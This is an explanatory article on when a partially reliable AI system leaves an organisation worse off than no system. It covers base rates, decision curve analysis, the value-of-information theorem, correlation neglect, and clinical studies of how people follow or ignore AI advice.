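# When deploying a partially reliable AI system is worse than deploying nothing

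## What it means for an AI system to be worse than nothing

An AI system is worse than nothing when the organisation using it gets worse results than it would have without the system. This compares the people, procedures and software together with the baseline, which is whatever would have happened had nobody installed the software. A partially reliable system does better than chance but errs often enough for its errors to matter. Such a system can leave the organisation below the baseline even if it is not bad at its task. This is puzzling at first, because it seems the organisation could ignore the system's output and be no worse off.

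Engineers met this problem long before machine learning. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who automate whatever they can leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks. The operator must watch a machine that seldom fails, which people cannot do effectively for more than about half an hour, and take over when it does fail, with skills that have decayed in the meantime. Bainbridge also cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which a system performed worse with computer aiding, because operators made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) later named three ways people go wrong with automation: misuse (relying on it too much), disuse (neglecting it, commonly after false alarms) and abuse (automating functions without regard for the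 people who must work with the result).

A partially reliable AI system can produce worse results than no system in several ways. People may follow its wrong advice, or stop responding to its alarms because most are false. They may check its output less because it is usually right. They may lose the skill to take over when it fails, or make the same errors as the system they are supposed to check. In fraud control and war, opponents can also learn how the system decides and work around it. A standard theorem holds that free information never makes an ideal decision maker worse off, so each of these harms can occur only when one of the theorem's assumptions fails.

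### Why the AI's own accuracy does not settle it

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., Nature Medicine, 2026) reports a randomised experiment in which 1,298 British adults read short medical scenarios, then said which conditions might explain the symptoms and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people who consulted them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge, and had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the people who consulted the models.

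In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the facts. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their answers. The groups did not differ significantly in their choice of what to do, but on the other measure users would have done better without the models, even though the models were right about 95% of the time. These models are now old, and a current one may well ask better questions, so the size of the gap is a poor guide to how current models would do.

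Comparing accuracy is almost enough to tell whether an AI is worse than nothing, but only when the person has no part in the decision. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) simulates a decision maker who accepts every recommendation from a slightly more accurate AI. The AI does better because the person's judgment never interacts with its recommendations. Most real deployments keep a person in the decision, so an evaluation also has to measure that interaction.

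### The baseline

Deploying nothing usually leaves an existing practice in place. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) defines the baseline as what the organisation does now, which may be a manual rule, a bureaucratic process, an informal bias or inaction. It adds that many organisations resist stating their baseline explicitly because it is embarrassing.

The choice of baseline matters because the same system can beat one baseline and lose to another. Suppose an office has 10,000 cases, of which 100 are bad, such as fraudulent claims. The base rate, the share of all cases that are bad, is 1%. A detector flags 90 of the 100 bad cases, a sensitivity of 90%, and 495 of the 9,900 good ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. This is far better than chance, since a coin or a lottery would flag good and bad cases at the same rate. Yet only 90 of the 585 alarms, or 15.4%, are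 right, because the base rate is so low. If 1,000 of the 10,000 cases were bad, the same detector would raise 900 correct alarms and 450 false ones, and two thirds of its alarms would be right. Parasuraman and Riley trace many false-alarm problems to designers who set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering how rare the condition is.

Whether 90 catches are worth 495 false alarms depends on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) derives this ratio from the threshold, the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. A doctor willing to do ten biopsies, but no more, to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, which implies that missing such a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. The net benefit is the number of correct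 alarms minus t/(1 − t) times the number of false alarms, where t is the threshold. The table applies this formula to the office at two thresholds. The row for human reviewers is invented to represent a competent existing team.

| Arrangement | Bad cases caught | Good cases flagged | Net benefit at 10% threshold | Net benefit at 20% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random inspection of 585 cases | about 6 | about 579 | −59 | −139 |
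| Detector | 90 | 495 | 35 | −34 |
| Human reviewers reading every file | 80 | 100 | 69 | 55 |
| Acting on every case | 100 | 9,900 | −1,000 | −2,375 |

At a 10% threshold, the detector beats no review but loses to the reviewers, although it catches more bad cases than they do. At 20%, it is worse than no review. It beats random inspection at both thresholds, so an office required to inspect 585 cases should want the detector even at 20%, where an office free to inspect none should not. These calculations leave out the labour of reading 10,000 files, which could easily reverse the conclusion about the reviewers.

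*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) gives general forms of two of these break-even conditions, where benefits and harms cancel. A detector beats acting on nobody exactly when the share of its alarms that are right exceeds the threshold, and it beats acting on everybody exactly when the share of bad cases among those it did not flag is below the threshold. In the office those shares are 15.4% and about 0.11% (10 bad cases among 9,415 unflagged), so the detector beats both policies only for thresholds between the two.

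Vickers and colleagues warn that a model that outputs risk scores can rank patients well and still cause harm. If every score from a good cancer model were divided by ten, the model would rank patients exactly as well as before. But a man whose true risk is 40% would be told 4% and decline a biopsy, which could leave an aggressive cancer undetected.

### Corrected errors against introduced errors

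When people see an AI system's output before deciding, they are more accurate with the system than without it only if it helps them correct more errors than it introduces.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) includes a dataset in which radiologists judged knee MRI scans, saw the verdict of a simulated AI, and then gave a final answer. Of 1,548 judgments, 47 changed from wrong to right and 32 from right to wrong. This net gain of 15 raised the radiologists' accuracy from 76% before they saw the AI's verdict to 77% after. The AI alone was 80% accurate.

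The counts also show why the gain was so small. In 284 judgments, the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the radiologist switched to the right answer in only 46 (16%). In another 223, the radiologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the radiologist switched to the wrong answer in 21 (9%). The other 12 changes went against both the radiologist's first answer and the AI's, so they seem more likely to have come from a second look than from the advice.

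In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians an assistant that answers clinical questions with citations. Across 736 decisions, the physicians corrected 110 errors and introduced 23, and their mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They gave up a right answer for the assistant's wrong one in 17 of 48 opportunities (about 35%), nearly four times the radiologists' rate. They still gained far more, partly because they accepted good advice much more readily and partly because the assistant was right in most of the disagreements. The rate at which people adopt wrong advice is therefore not enough to determine whether an assistant leaves them worse off.

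Other recent trials fall on both sides of these two. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which the same pathologists worked with and without the AI. Of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, 477 corrected a wrong answer and 32 lost accuracy. In the radiology data of *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), accuracy was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, a gain that a little extra time or expense could cancel. An updated version of *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes 101 American physicians who managed cases better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, even though some of those assigned to the AI never used it. The comparison should include these non-users, since an organisation that buys a system will also have staff who don't use it.

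Accuracy gives a missed tumour and a false alarm equal weight. If the 47 corrected judgments in the knee study had all been false alarms and the 32 spoiled ones had all become missed lesions, the extra percentage point of accuracy would have left patients worse off under almost any sensible weighting of the two errors. The errors a system corrects and the errors it introduces both need to be weighted by their severity, as in the office example.

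### Worse than the better partner, or worse than no AI

The radiologists in the knee study did better with the AI than without it, but worse than the AI would have done alone. Researchers call the first result augmentation. Impairment is the opposite, when people do worse with the AI than without it. Complementarity, which some papers call synergy, requires people with the AI to do better than either the people or the AI alone. A system can be useful without achieving complementarity. If the baseline is people working alone, a system is worse than nothing only when it causes impairment.

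Campagner and colleagues apply both tests to seven clinical datasets, three of them from one endoscopy project.

| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Errors corrected | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 47 | 32 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 12 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 48 | 21 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding potential | 73% | 83% | 78% | 380 | 128 |
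| Endoscopy, inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 187 | 71 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 226 | 156 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,072 | 713 |

Assisted clinicians beat unassisted ones in all seven. They also beat the AI alone in three (the X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions), the same three in which unassisted clinicians outperformed the AI. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern in the other four a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts fit at least as well with clinicians being too reluctant to accept the AI's advice. In all four, clinicians overruled the AI often, and more often when it was right than when it was wrong (238 times against 202 on the knee scans, 649 against 410 on bleeding potential).

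Seven wins out of seven is encouraging for imperfect systems, but the study's design favoured that result. Every clinician committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, so the AI could not make anyone look less carefully at the case. Five of the seven AIs were also simulated. The result may not hold in a hospital that shows the AI's verdict first to tired staff for two years.

The wider literature shows the same pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pools 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations on average. In the 171 results that also measured the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), also found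 that people with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two, mostly with older kinds of AI.

So AI assistance does not typically impair people's performance in experiments, and quoting the −0.35 as proof that it does confuses the two comparisons. The average benefit also does not show that any particular deployment helps. Results vary greatly between studies, the benefit was larger where the AI alone outperformed the person, and the uneven spread of published results suggests that small studies may inflate the average. Vaccaro and colleagues also caution that their estimates do not cover longer-term outcomes such as learning, skill retention and organisational performance.

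## When an informative signal makes decisions worse

I. J. Good published the best-known proof that free information never hurts an ideal person deciding alone in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds the argument earlier in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. In the early 1950s, David Blackwell had proved the broader result that a source of information is at least as useful as any copy of it with noise added, whatever the decision. Having no information is equivalent to having a copy that is all noise, so having some information cannot be worse.

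### The proof and its assumptions

Suppose a person must choose one of several acts and can first see a signal at no cost. If she chooses without looking, she takes the act that is best on average over everything the signal might have shown. If she looks first, she takes the act that is best given what it did show. Her original choice is still open to her, so whatever the signal shows she expects to do at least as well as before, and the same is then true on average. In symbols, with s for the signal, d for the act and EU for expected utility:

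max over d of Σ P(s) × EU(d | s) ≤ Σ P(s) × max over d of EU(d | s)

The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the signal shows.

In the office with 10,000 cases, only 15.4% of the detector's alarms are right. An ideal officer with a 20% threshold would therefore ignore every alarm and have a net benefit of zero, the same as without the detector. The loss of 34 at that threshold occurs only if someone acts on the alarms anyway.

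The proof needs several assumptions, and each can fail when an organisation deploys an AI system:

- The signal is free. In practice reading alarms takes time, and staff could have spent that time on other files.
- Seeing the signal changes nothing except what the person believes. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who gives a similar proof, points out that the answer must make no difference to what any act is worth in a given state of the world. Opponents who react to the system break this assumption. So does a person who examines a case less closely because an AI has already examined it.
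- The person's probabilities are right. The proof shows only that she expects to do better. If she is mistaken about how the AI's errors relate to her own, she can expect to gain and still lose.
- She then picks the best act by those probabilities. A clerk who must follow the system's verdict, or who would take the blame for overruling it, may not.
- She wants what the organisation wants.

*Can free evidence be bad* argues that the theorem also doesn't apply to people whose beliefs are too vague to express as single probabilities. Most people facing an unfamiliar system probably have beliefs this vague.

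The assumption about probabilities deserves the most attention, because a careful and honest person can violate it without noticing.

### Evidence counted twice

Suppose a physician and an AI each screen patients for a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000. Each flags 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) use these figures in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* to show how much two sources can add to each other. A flag from either one, considered alone, raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. Flags from both raise it to 83.1% if the physician and the AI err independently.

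If the AI instead reads the same X-ray as the physician and flags exactly the patients she flags, its flag adds no information, and the probability of disease stays at 6.5%. A physician who mistakes the agreement for independent confirmation will still estimate it at 83.1%. If she treats whenever she thinks disease is more likely than not, she will treat about 107 patients in every 10,000, of whom 100 are healthy, whereas without the AI she would have treated nobody.

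The physician's mistake is correlation neglect, which means treating two sources as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The AI in this example is exactly as accurate as she is, and she knows its error rates, but she wrongly assumes that its errors are independent of hers.

### New information minus a penalty for misuse

Amin and colleagues turn this into a general account of when assistance helps. Its central result is easiest to derive when the task is to estimate a number and the loss is the squared error. Call the best estimate anyone could make from the person's evidence and the AI's output together the ideal estimate. The person's actual error is then the ideal estimate's error plus the gap between her estimate and the ideal one. The ideal estimate already uses everything available, so whatever error remains in it is unrelated to that gap. The cross term therefore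 averages to zero and the squared errors simply add:

loss with AI = ideal loss with AI + average squared gap

Subtracting both sides from the person's loss without the AI gives:

gain from AI = value of the AI's new information − misuse penalty

The value of the new information is the improvement an ideal user would get, which by Good's theorem is never negative. The misuse penalty is the average squared gap, so it is never negative either. Assistance makes people's decisions worse exactly when the penalty is larger than the value.

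The identity also holds for the logarithmic score, a common way of grading probability forecasts, but not for a plain count of right and wrong answers. The two terms are not independent, because people may misuse a more informative AI more badly. The first term can be small even for a very accurate AI, if most of its accuracy comes from evidence the person already has. A higher benchmark score may reflect more of that redundant evidence, in which case people using the AI gain little from the improvement.

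### The break-even precision

To quantify the two terms, Amin and colleagues assume there are many small, independent cues about an unknown quantity. The person averages the cues she has, and the AI's output is also an average of some of the cues. Overlap is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The precision of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error, so higher precision means a smaller typical error. The prior, which is what the person knows before she looks at the particular case, has its own precision.

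Write *p*, *h* and *a* for the precision of the prior, the human and the AI, λ for the overlap, and T for *p* + *h* + *a*. A person working alone has a loss of 1/(*p* + *h*). A person who neglects the correlation weights the prior, her own estimate and the AI's by their precisions, as if all three were independent. Her error is then a weighted sum of three errors, with weights *p*/T, *h*/T and *a*/T. Their variances are 1/*p*, 1/*h* and 1/*a*, so the three contribute (*p* + *h* + *a*)/T², or 1/T. But her error and the AI's partly come from the same cues and have a covariance of λ/*h*, which adds 2λ*a*/T². In full:

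assisted loss = 1/T + 2λ*a*/T²

Assistance helps if this is smaller than 1/(*p* + *h*). Multiplying both sides by T²(*p* + *h*) and cancelling leaves the break-even condition:

*a* > (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1)

If the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, and even a very weak AI helps. Above one half, the AI must be precise enough to make up for the double counting. The required precision rises with the overlap and with how much the person already knows. The same AI can therefore help a novice and harm an expert, who knows more and probably already has more of the AI's cues.

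The table gives an example with a prior precision of 1, a human precision of 1 and an overlap of 0.67. The threshold is then 0.68. Lower losses are better.

| AI precision | Person with AI, neglecting correlation | Ideal user of the same AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.500 | 0.500 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.511 | 0.491 | 0.769 |
| 0.68 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.595 |
| 1 | 0.482 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 1.3 | 0.463 | 0.427 | 0.435 |

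At a precision of 0.3, the AI's new information is worth 0.009 and the misuse penalty is 0.020, so the person does worse with the AI than without it. At a precision of 1, the information is worth 0.045 and the penalty is 0.027, so she does better with the AI than either would alone. Above a precision of about 1.10, the AI alone does better than the person using it. An ideal user would still do better than the AI alone, because some of her cues are missing from its output. If the overlap were above 0.75, no level of AI precision would make the person using the AI do better than both the person alone and the AI alone.

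A precision of 0.3 is close to the worst possible for this person, yet it raises her loss by only about 2%. In this model, double counting can raise a person's loss to at most 12.5% above the unassisted level, which happens when the overlap is complete and the AI's precision is one third of *p* + *h*. The physician who treated 100 healthy patients did far worse because her choice was all or nothing, and the AI's agreement raised her belief from 6.5% to 83.1%, past the 50% above which she treats.

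Amin and colleagues argue that overlap depends mostly on the field of work and changes little from one generation of AI to the next. If a better AI draws more cues from the same pool, it picks up new and redundant ones in roughly fixed proportions. An organisation whose staff are worse off with a weak AI might then get past the threshold by waiting for a stronger one. The argument fails if developers give the AI new kinds of data, such as from a sensor the staff do not have, or if the staff change what they look at. Training the AI to predict what people miss, which Amin and colleagues recommend, would lower the overlap directly.

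### Evidence that people neglect correlation

The clearest evidence comes from a laboratory experiment. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number based on independent, unbiased estimates from four computers. One group received the four estimates. The other received the first estimate and its average with each of the other three. Simple arithmetic recovers the original four, so both groups had the same information.

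Suppose the first computer's estimate is 200 and the others are all 100. The right answer is the average, 125. A subject in the second group would receive 200, 150, 150 and 150. Averaging these would give 162.5, which is too high because the first estimate is included in all four figures.

Enke and Zimmermann score each subject on a scale where 0 means full correction for the repetition and 1 means none. The median score was 0.68 in the group that saw correlated figures and 0.05 in the group that saw independent ones, with 47 subjects in each. A subject with a score of 0.68 would answer about 150 in the example. When higher stakes raised the correlated group's average earnings from about €10 to €19, the median barely changed, to 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median with correlated figures was 0.00. Most subjects had the arithmetic skills they needed, and Enke and Zimmermann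 report that drawing attention to the correlation and the underlying independent signals had large effects on beliefs.

It is uncertain whether this carries over to AI advice. People at work usually cannot work out exactly how their sources overlap, as the subjects could, so they may neglect the overlap more often. But professionals handle the same kind of case every day and might learn which sources repeat each other.

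In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, the X-ray with an AI's probabilities, the X-ray with the patient's clinical history, and the X-ray with both. Most saw each patient once. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings, and 35 read 50 patients' X-rays first without the AI and then with it. The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. The researchers graded every answer against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists.

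The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its predictions did not significantly improve their average accuracy. Their probability estimates did move 18% closer to the AI's. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average deviation from the specialists' opinion by 4%. A statistical combination of the radiologists' unassisted answers and the AI's would have outperformed 86% of the radiologists, so there was room for improvement.

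The average effect was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Assistance helped when the AI's predicted probability of a finding was close to zero and hurt when it was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure beforehand and hurt those who were already confident that there was no finding. Assistance could not have hurt someone in this way if they had started with correct beliefs and updated them properly.

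Agarwal and colleagues then estimated how the radiologists had combined their own evidence with the AI's. An ideal user would give a weight of 1 both to her own evidence and to whatever the AI adds to it. The radiologists gave their own evidence a weight of 0.88 and the AI's only 0.26. In the best-fitting model, they also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own, although both came from the same X-ray and the researchers had told them that the AI used nothing else. Two models in which radiologists allow for the dependence fitted far worse.

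Ignoring the dependence can move people in the wrong direction. For example, if a finding occurs in 15% of patients, an AI probability of 30% is, by itself, evidence that the finding is present. But a radiologist who has already noticed a suspicious shadow may expect the AI's figure to be higher than 30%, in which case she should become less confident. If she ignores the dependence, she becomes more confident instead.

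The results below group the readings by how this kind of neglect should affect them. Deviation is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, so a negative change is an improvement.

| What a radiologist who ignores the dependence would do | Share of readings | Actual change in deviation with AI | Change for an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update in the right direction, and no further than she should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
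| Update in the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Update in the wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Averaged over all readings, the actual change was almost exactly zero. The AI made the radiologists worse on average in two groups that together cover three quarters of the readings, but a large gain in the remaining quarter offset this. An ideal user would have reduced the deviation by about 0.077, roughly a third of the radiologists' average deviation.

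There is reason for caution because the researchers graded answers against expert opinion, not the patients' true condition. When they used the other participants' pooled judgments instead, the AI beat fewer than half of the radiologists, though the effects of assistance kept the same general pattern. The researchers did not preregister their model of belief updating. CheXpert dates from 2019, and a current system would be more accurate.

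### When distrust protects people

Agarwal and colleagues prove that giving the AI too little weight can never, by itself, make a person's decisions worse. Someone who moves part of the way towards the right probability changes her decision only if moving all the way would also have changed it. Giving the AI too much weight can make her decisions worse, because she may move past the right probability.

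Suppose a person in Amin and colleagues' model neglects the correlation and also counts the AI at only a fraction *b* of its true precision. The same algebra as before shows that a weak AI can harm her only if the overlap exceeds 1 − *b*/2. That cut-off is 0.5 with full trust (*b* = 1) and 0.87 with the radiologists' weight of 0.26.

In the worked example, where the overlap is 0.67 and the AI's precision is 0.3, a person who neglects the correlation and also distrusts the AI has a loss of 0.492. Her two mistakes nearly cancel, since an ideal user's loss is 0.491. A person who neglects the correlation but trusts the AI fully has a loss of 0.511. Even when the AI's precision is 1, the distrustful person does slightly better than the trusting one, with a loss of 0.473 against 0.482.

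Encouraging staff to trust an AI more could make their decisions worse unless they also learn which of its evidence they already have. The example probably makes distrust look more helpful than it is, though. The radiologists made both mistakes and still gained nothing on average, perhaps because the overlap was higher than 0.67 or because real readings do not follow the simple distributions the model assumes.

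Agarwal and colleagues instead conclude that cases should be divided between radiologists and the AI. In their calculations, the best policy for one common finding, airspace opacity, uses the AI's prediction to decide who reads each X-ray. When missing a finding is harmful enough, radiologists take about 51% of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction, and the AI decides the rest. This policy depends on radiologists continuing to make mistakes in how they use the predictions, since an ideal user should almost always see them.

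### No rule for combining is safe by default

Decisions can get worse even when a fixed formula, such as averaging the two probabilities, replaces the person's judgment, so psychology can't be the whole explanation. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) considers fixed rules that turn agents' probabilities into a verdict on a yes-or-no question. It assumes the agents are calibrated, meaning that when an agent gives a probability of 60%, the answer is yes 60% of the time. The paper proves that any rule guaranteed to be at least as accurate as the *least* accurate agent must in effect always follow the same agent.

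A small example based on their proof shows why. A doctor and an AI assess 17 patients, of whom 3 are sick:

- The doctor gives 12 of the healthy patients a probability of 0%. She gives 60% to the other five, who are the 3 sick patients and 2 healthy ones.
- The AI gives 0% to those 2 healthy patients and 20% to the other fifteen, who are the 3 sick patients and the 12 healthy ones.

The doctor and the AI are both perfectly calibrated. The doctor alone calls five patients sick and diagnoses 15 of the 17 correctly. The AI alone calls nobody sick and diagnoses 14 correctly. Averaging their probabilities gives each sick patient a 40% chance of being sick, so this rule misses all three and also gets 14 right. Going with whichever of the two is more confident gives the same result, because the AI's 20% is further from 50% than the doctor's 60%.

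So far the rule has only matched the AI. If we add another 17 patients with the roles reversed, the doctor and the AI are each right on 29 of the 34 patients, and the rule is right on 28. Combining them is therefore worse than using either alone, even though neither is biased.

Yet the probabilities contain enough information to get all 34 right. Whenever the doctor or the AI gives 60% and the other gives 20%, the patient is sick. Learning this takes records of what happened when they disagreed in this way, because the two probabilities and their separate track records are not enough to show it.

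Peng and colleagues explain that collaboration works in other settings because either the agents' errors are independent, as when many jurors vote separately, or someone has learned from data how the agents' answers are related. They also note one safe exception to always following the same agent, which is to let the other agent overrule it when the other is completely certain. This is safe because a calibrated agent is always right when it is certain, so the exception doesn't extend to an agent that is only 95% sure.

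The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds in every possible situation, including ones contrived to defeat a given rule. Most situations are not contrived, so the theorem does not imply that combining usually fails. If the agents must report a probability and the loss is squared error, the plain average of their reports is guaranteed never to be worse than the worse of the two. But for an organisation making yes-or-no decisions, having a well-calibrated AI and well-calibrated staff does not ensure that the two together will do better than the staff did alone.

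### When people simply obey the system

In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who accepts every output gets the same result as the AI acting alone, so the harm no longer depends on how much her evidence overlaps with the AI's. If the person in the example obeys an AI of precision 0.3, her loss is 0.769, compared with 0.500 without the AI. Obeying therefore raises her loss by 54%, while double counting the same AI's evidence raised it by about 2%. She is better off obeying only if the AI's precision is higher than her own.

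For a detector that raises alarms, the corresponding test is the net benefit, a measure from Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006). Vickers and colleagues also write it in terms of rates, which shows how it depends on the base rate:

net benefit = sensitivity × prevalence − (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence) × *w*

Prevalence is the base rate, specificity is the share of good cases that the detector doesn't flag, and *w* is the harm of a false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of a catch. For the office detector, the formula gives 0.90 × 0.01 − 0.05 × 0.99 × *w*, or 0.009 − 0.0495*w*, which is zero when *w* is about 0.18. If staff act on every alarm, the detector is worse than doing nothing when the harm of a false alarm exceeds about 18% of the benefit of a catch.

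The break-even cost depends heavily on the base rate. If 10% of the cases were bad, the office would benefit from following the same detector as long as a false alarm cost less than twice what a catch is worth. If only 0.1% were bad, it would lose once a false alarm cost more than about 2% of what a catch is worth. A detector that is worth using in one district can therefore do harm in another, even with the same error rates.

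The break-even point is much lower when the detector replaces the hypothetical team of reviewers. The switch gains 10 catches but adds 395 false alarms, so, ignoring labour costs, it is a net loss if one false alarm does more than about 2.5% as much harm as one catch does good.

Staff can raise the break-even cost by dismissing false alarms at a higher rate than correct ones. If they dismissed 60% of the false alarms and a third of the correct ones, 60 catches and 198 false alarms would remain, and the break-even cost would rise from 18% to 30%. They can't do this if they have only the detector's output, which gives them no basis for choosing between alarms.

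### What the models leave out

All these models describe a single encounter. Over months of use, a person might learn where an AI repeats her own evidence, and Amin and colleagues name this as a natural extension of their work. But to learn this she has to find out who was right, and in many jobs people find out late or only for the cases somebody chose to pursue.

The models also assume that the AI doesn't change the person's own evidence. The radiologists in the experiment read each X-ray about as carefully with the AI as without it, and took 4% longer with it. If the AI led people to look less closely, *h* would fall as *a* increased, and the break-even formula would understate the harm.

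Besides correlation neglect, Amin and colleagues mention overconfidence in one's own expertise and algorithm aversion (a reluctance to use algorithms) as kinds of misuse worth modelling. The threshold of (*p* + *h*)(2λ − 1) doesn't cover these, but their general identity does, since any departure from the ideal estimate adds to the penalty.

The models also barely cover AI that gives reasons. Agarwal and colleagues warn that their advice to divide cases between people and AI may not hold for generative systems. A language model that lists the evidence behind its answer could help a person notice that she has already counted it, and Enke and Zimmermann's results suggest that such reminders can work. But a fluent explanation could also make evidence she has already counted seem new.

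The largest practical gap is the measurement of overlap in real settings, which Amin and colleagues leave to future work. The formula gives an exact threshold, but to use it, an organisation must first estimate how much of its AI's evidence its staff already have.

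## Wrong advice, false alarms and the people who receive them

People who work with an imperfect aid can err by following it when it is wrong or by overriding it when it is right. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) use "over-reliance" for overriding too little and "under-reliance" for overriding too much. Under-reliance mostly means that an organisation misses an improvement, as in the earlier example of the distrustful user, so over-reliance is more likely to push performance below the baseline.

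A simple formula gives the break-even condition. Suppose people gain G percentage points of accuracy over working alone when the AI is right, and lose L points when it is wrong. If a share *e* of its advice is wrong, the AI leaves them better off on average only if:

(1 − *e*) × G > *e* × L

The break-even share of wrong advice is therefore G/(G + L). If people gain 10 points from right advice and lose 50 from wrong advice, the AI is worse than nothing once more than one recommendation in six is wrong. Using the formula requires measuring people's accuracy without advice, with right advice and with wrong advice. Several well-known experiments measured only two of the three.

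### Planted errors

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of automation bias in medicine. The researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram had a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

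The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right grade. The last column applies the break-even formula, assuming, only for illustration, that each group would be right 75% of the time alone.

| Radiologists | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Break-even share of wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 11% |
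| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 20% |

Wrong suggestions misled experienced radiologists too, though less than their less experienced colleagues. The experiment had no unaided group, so it shows how much a wrong suggestion sways radiologists but not whether they would have done better without suggestions. It also made 30% of the suggestions wrong, which Sánchez notes is a far higher error rate than that of systems in clinical use.

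In another experiment, ten readers from the British breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. If an AI missed one cancer in ten and lowered readers' sensitivity on those by the same 32 points, their sensitivity on the other nine would have to rise by about 3.6 points to offset the loss. A good AI could plausibly produce that gain, but a study with ten readers, on cases chosen to contain many errors, cannot show whether it would.

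Morey, Rayo and Woods tested a much larger group of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten patients in a simulated remote-monitoring job and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Everyone saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the AI's predicted percentage chance of an emergency, its annotations of the relevant data, both or neither.

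Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, and the most inaccurate ones worsened it by more than 100%. If both percentages are on the same scale, the AI stops helping when roughly one prediction in three is as wrong as the worst ones. A test limited to typical cases would have found only the gain. The researchers concluded that anyone testing such a system should measure how people do when it performs well, moderately and badly.

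People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert, and their accuracy fell to a similar extent in both cases. An organisation that replaces a fallible senior colleague with an equally fallible AI may therefore be no worse off in this respect, but one where people previously decided alone has added a new source of error.

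### Good advice that people ignore

People can also make too little use of good advice. Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to work through difficult written cases with either their usual digital resources alone or those resources plus GPT-4. The median score was 74% without the model and 76% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little, but the researchers suggested poor prompting, attachment to first impressions and dismissal of correct suggestions. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and physicians with GPT-5.4 outperformed colleagues without it in the trial described earlier.

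Vaccaro and colleagues' two meta-analyses, described earlier, found a similar shortfall on average. When people ignore advice from an AI that outperforms them, they do worse than the AI would alone, but no worse than they would without it.

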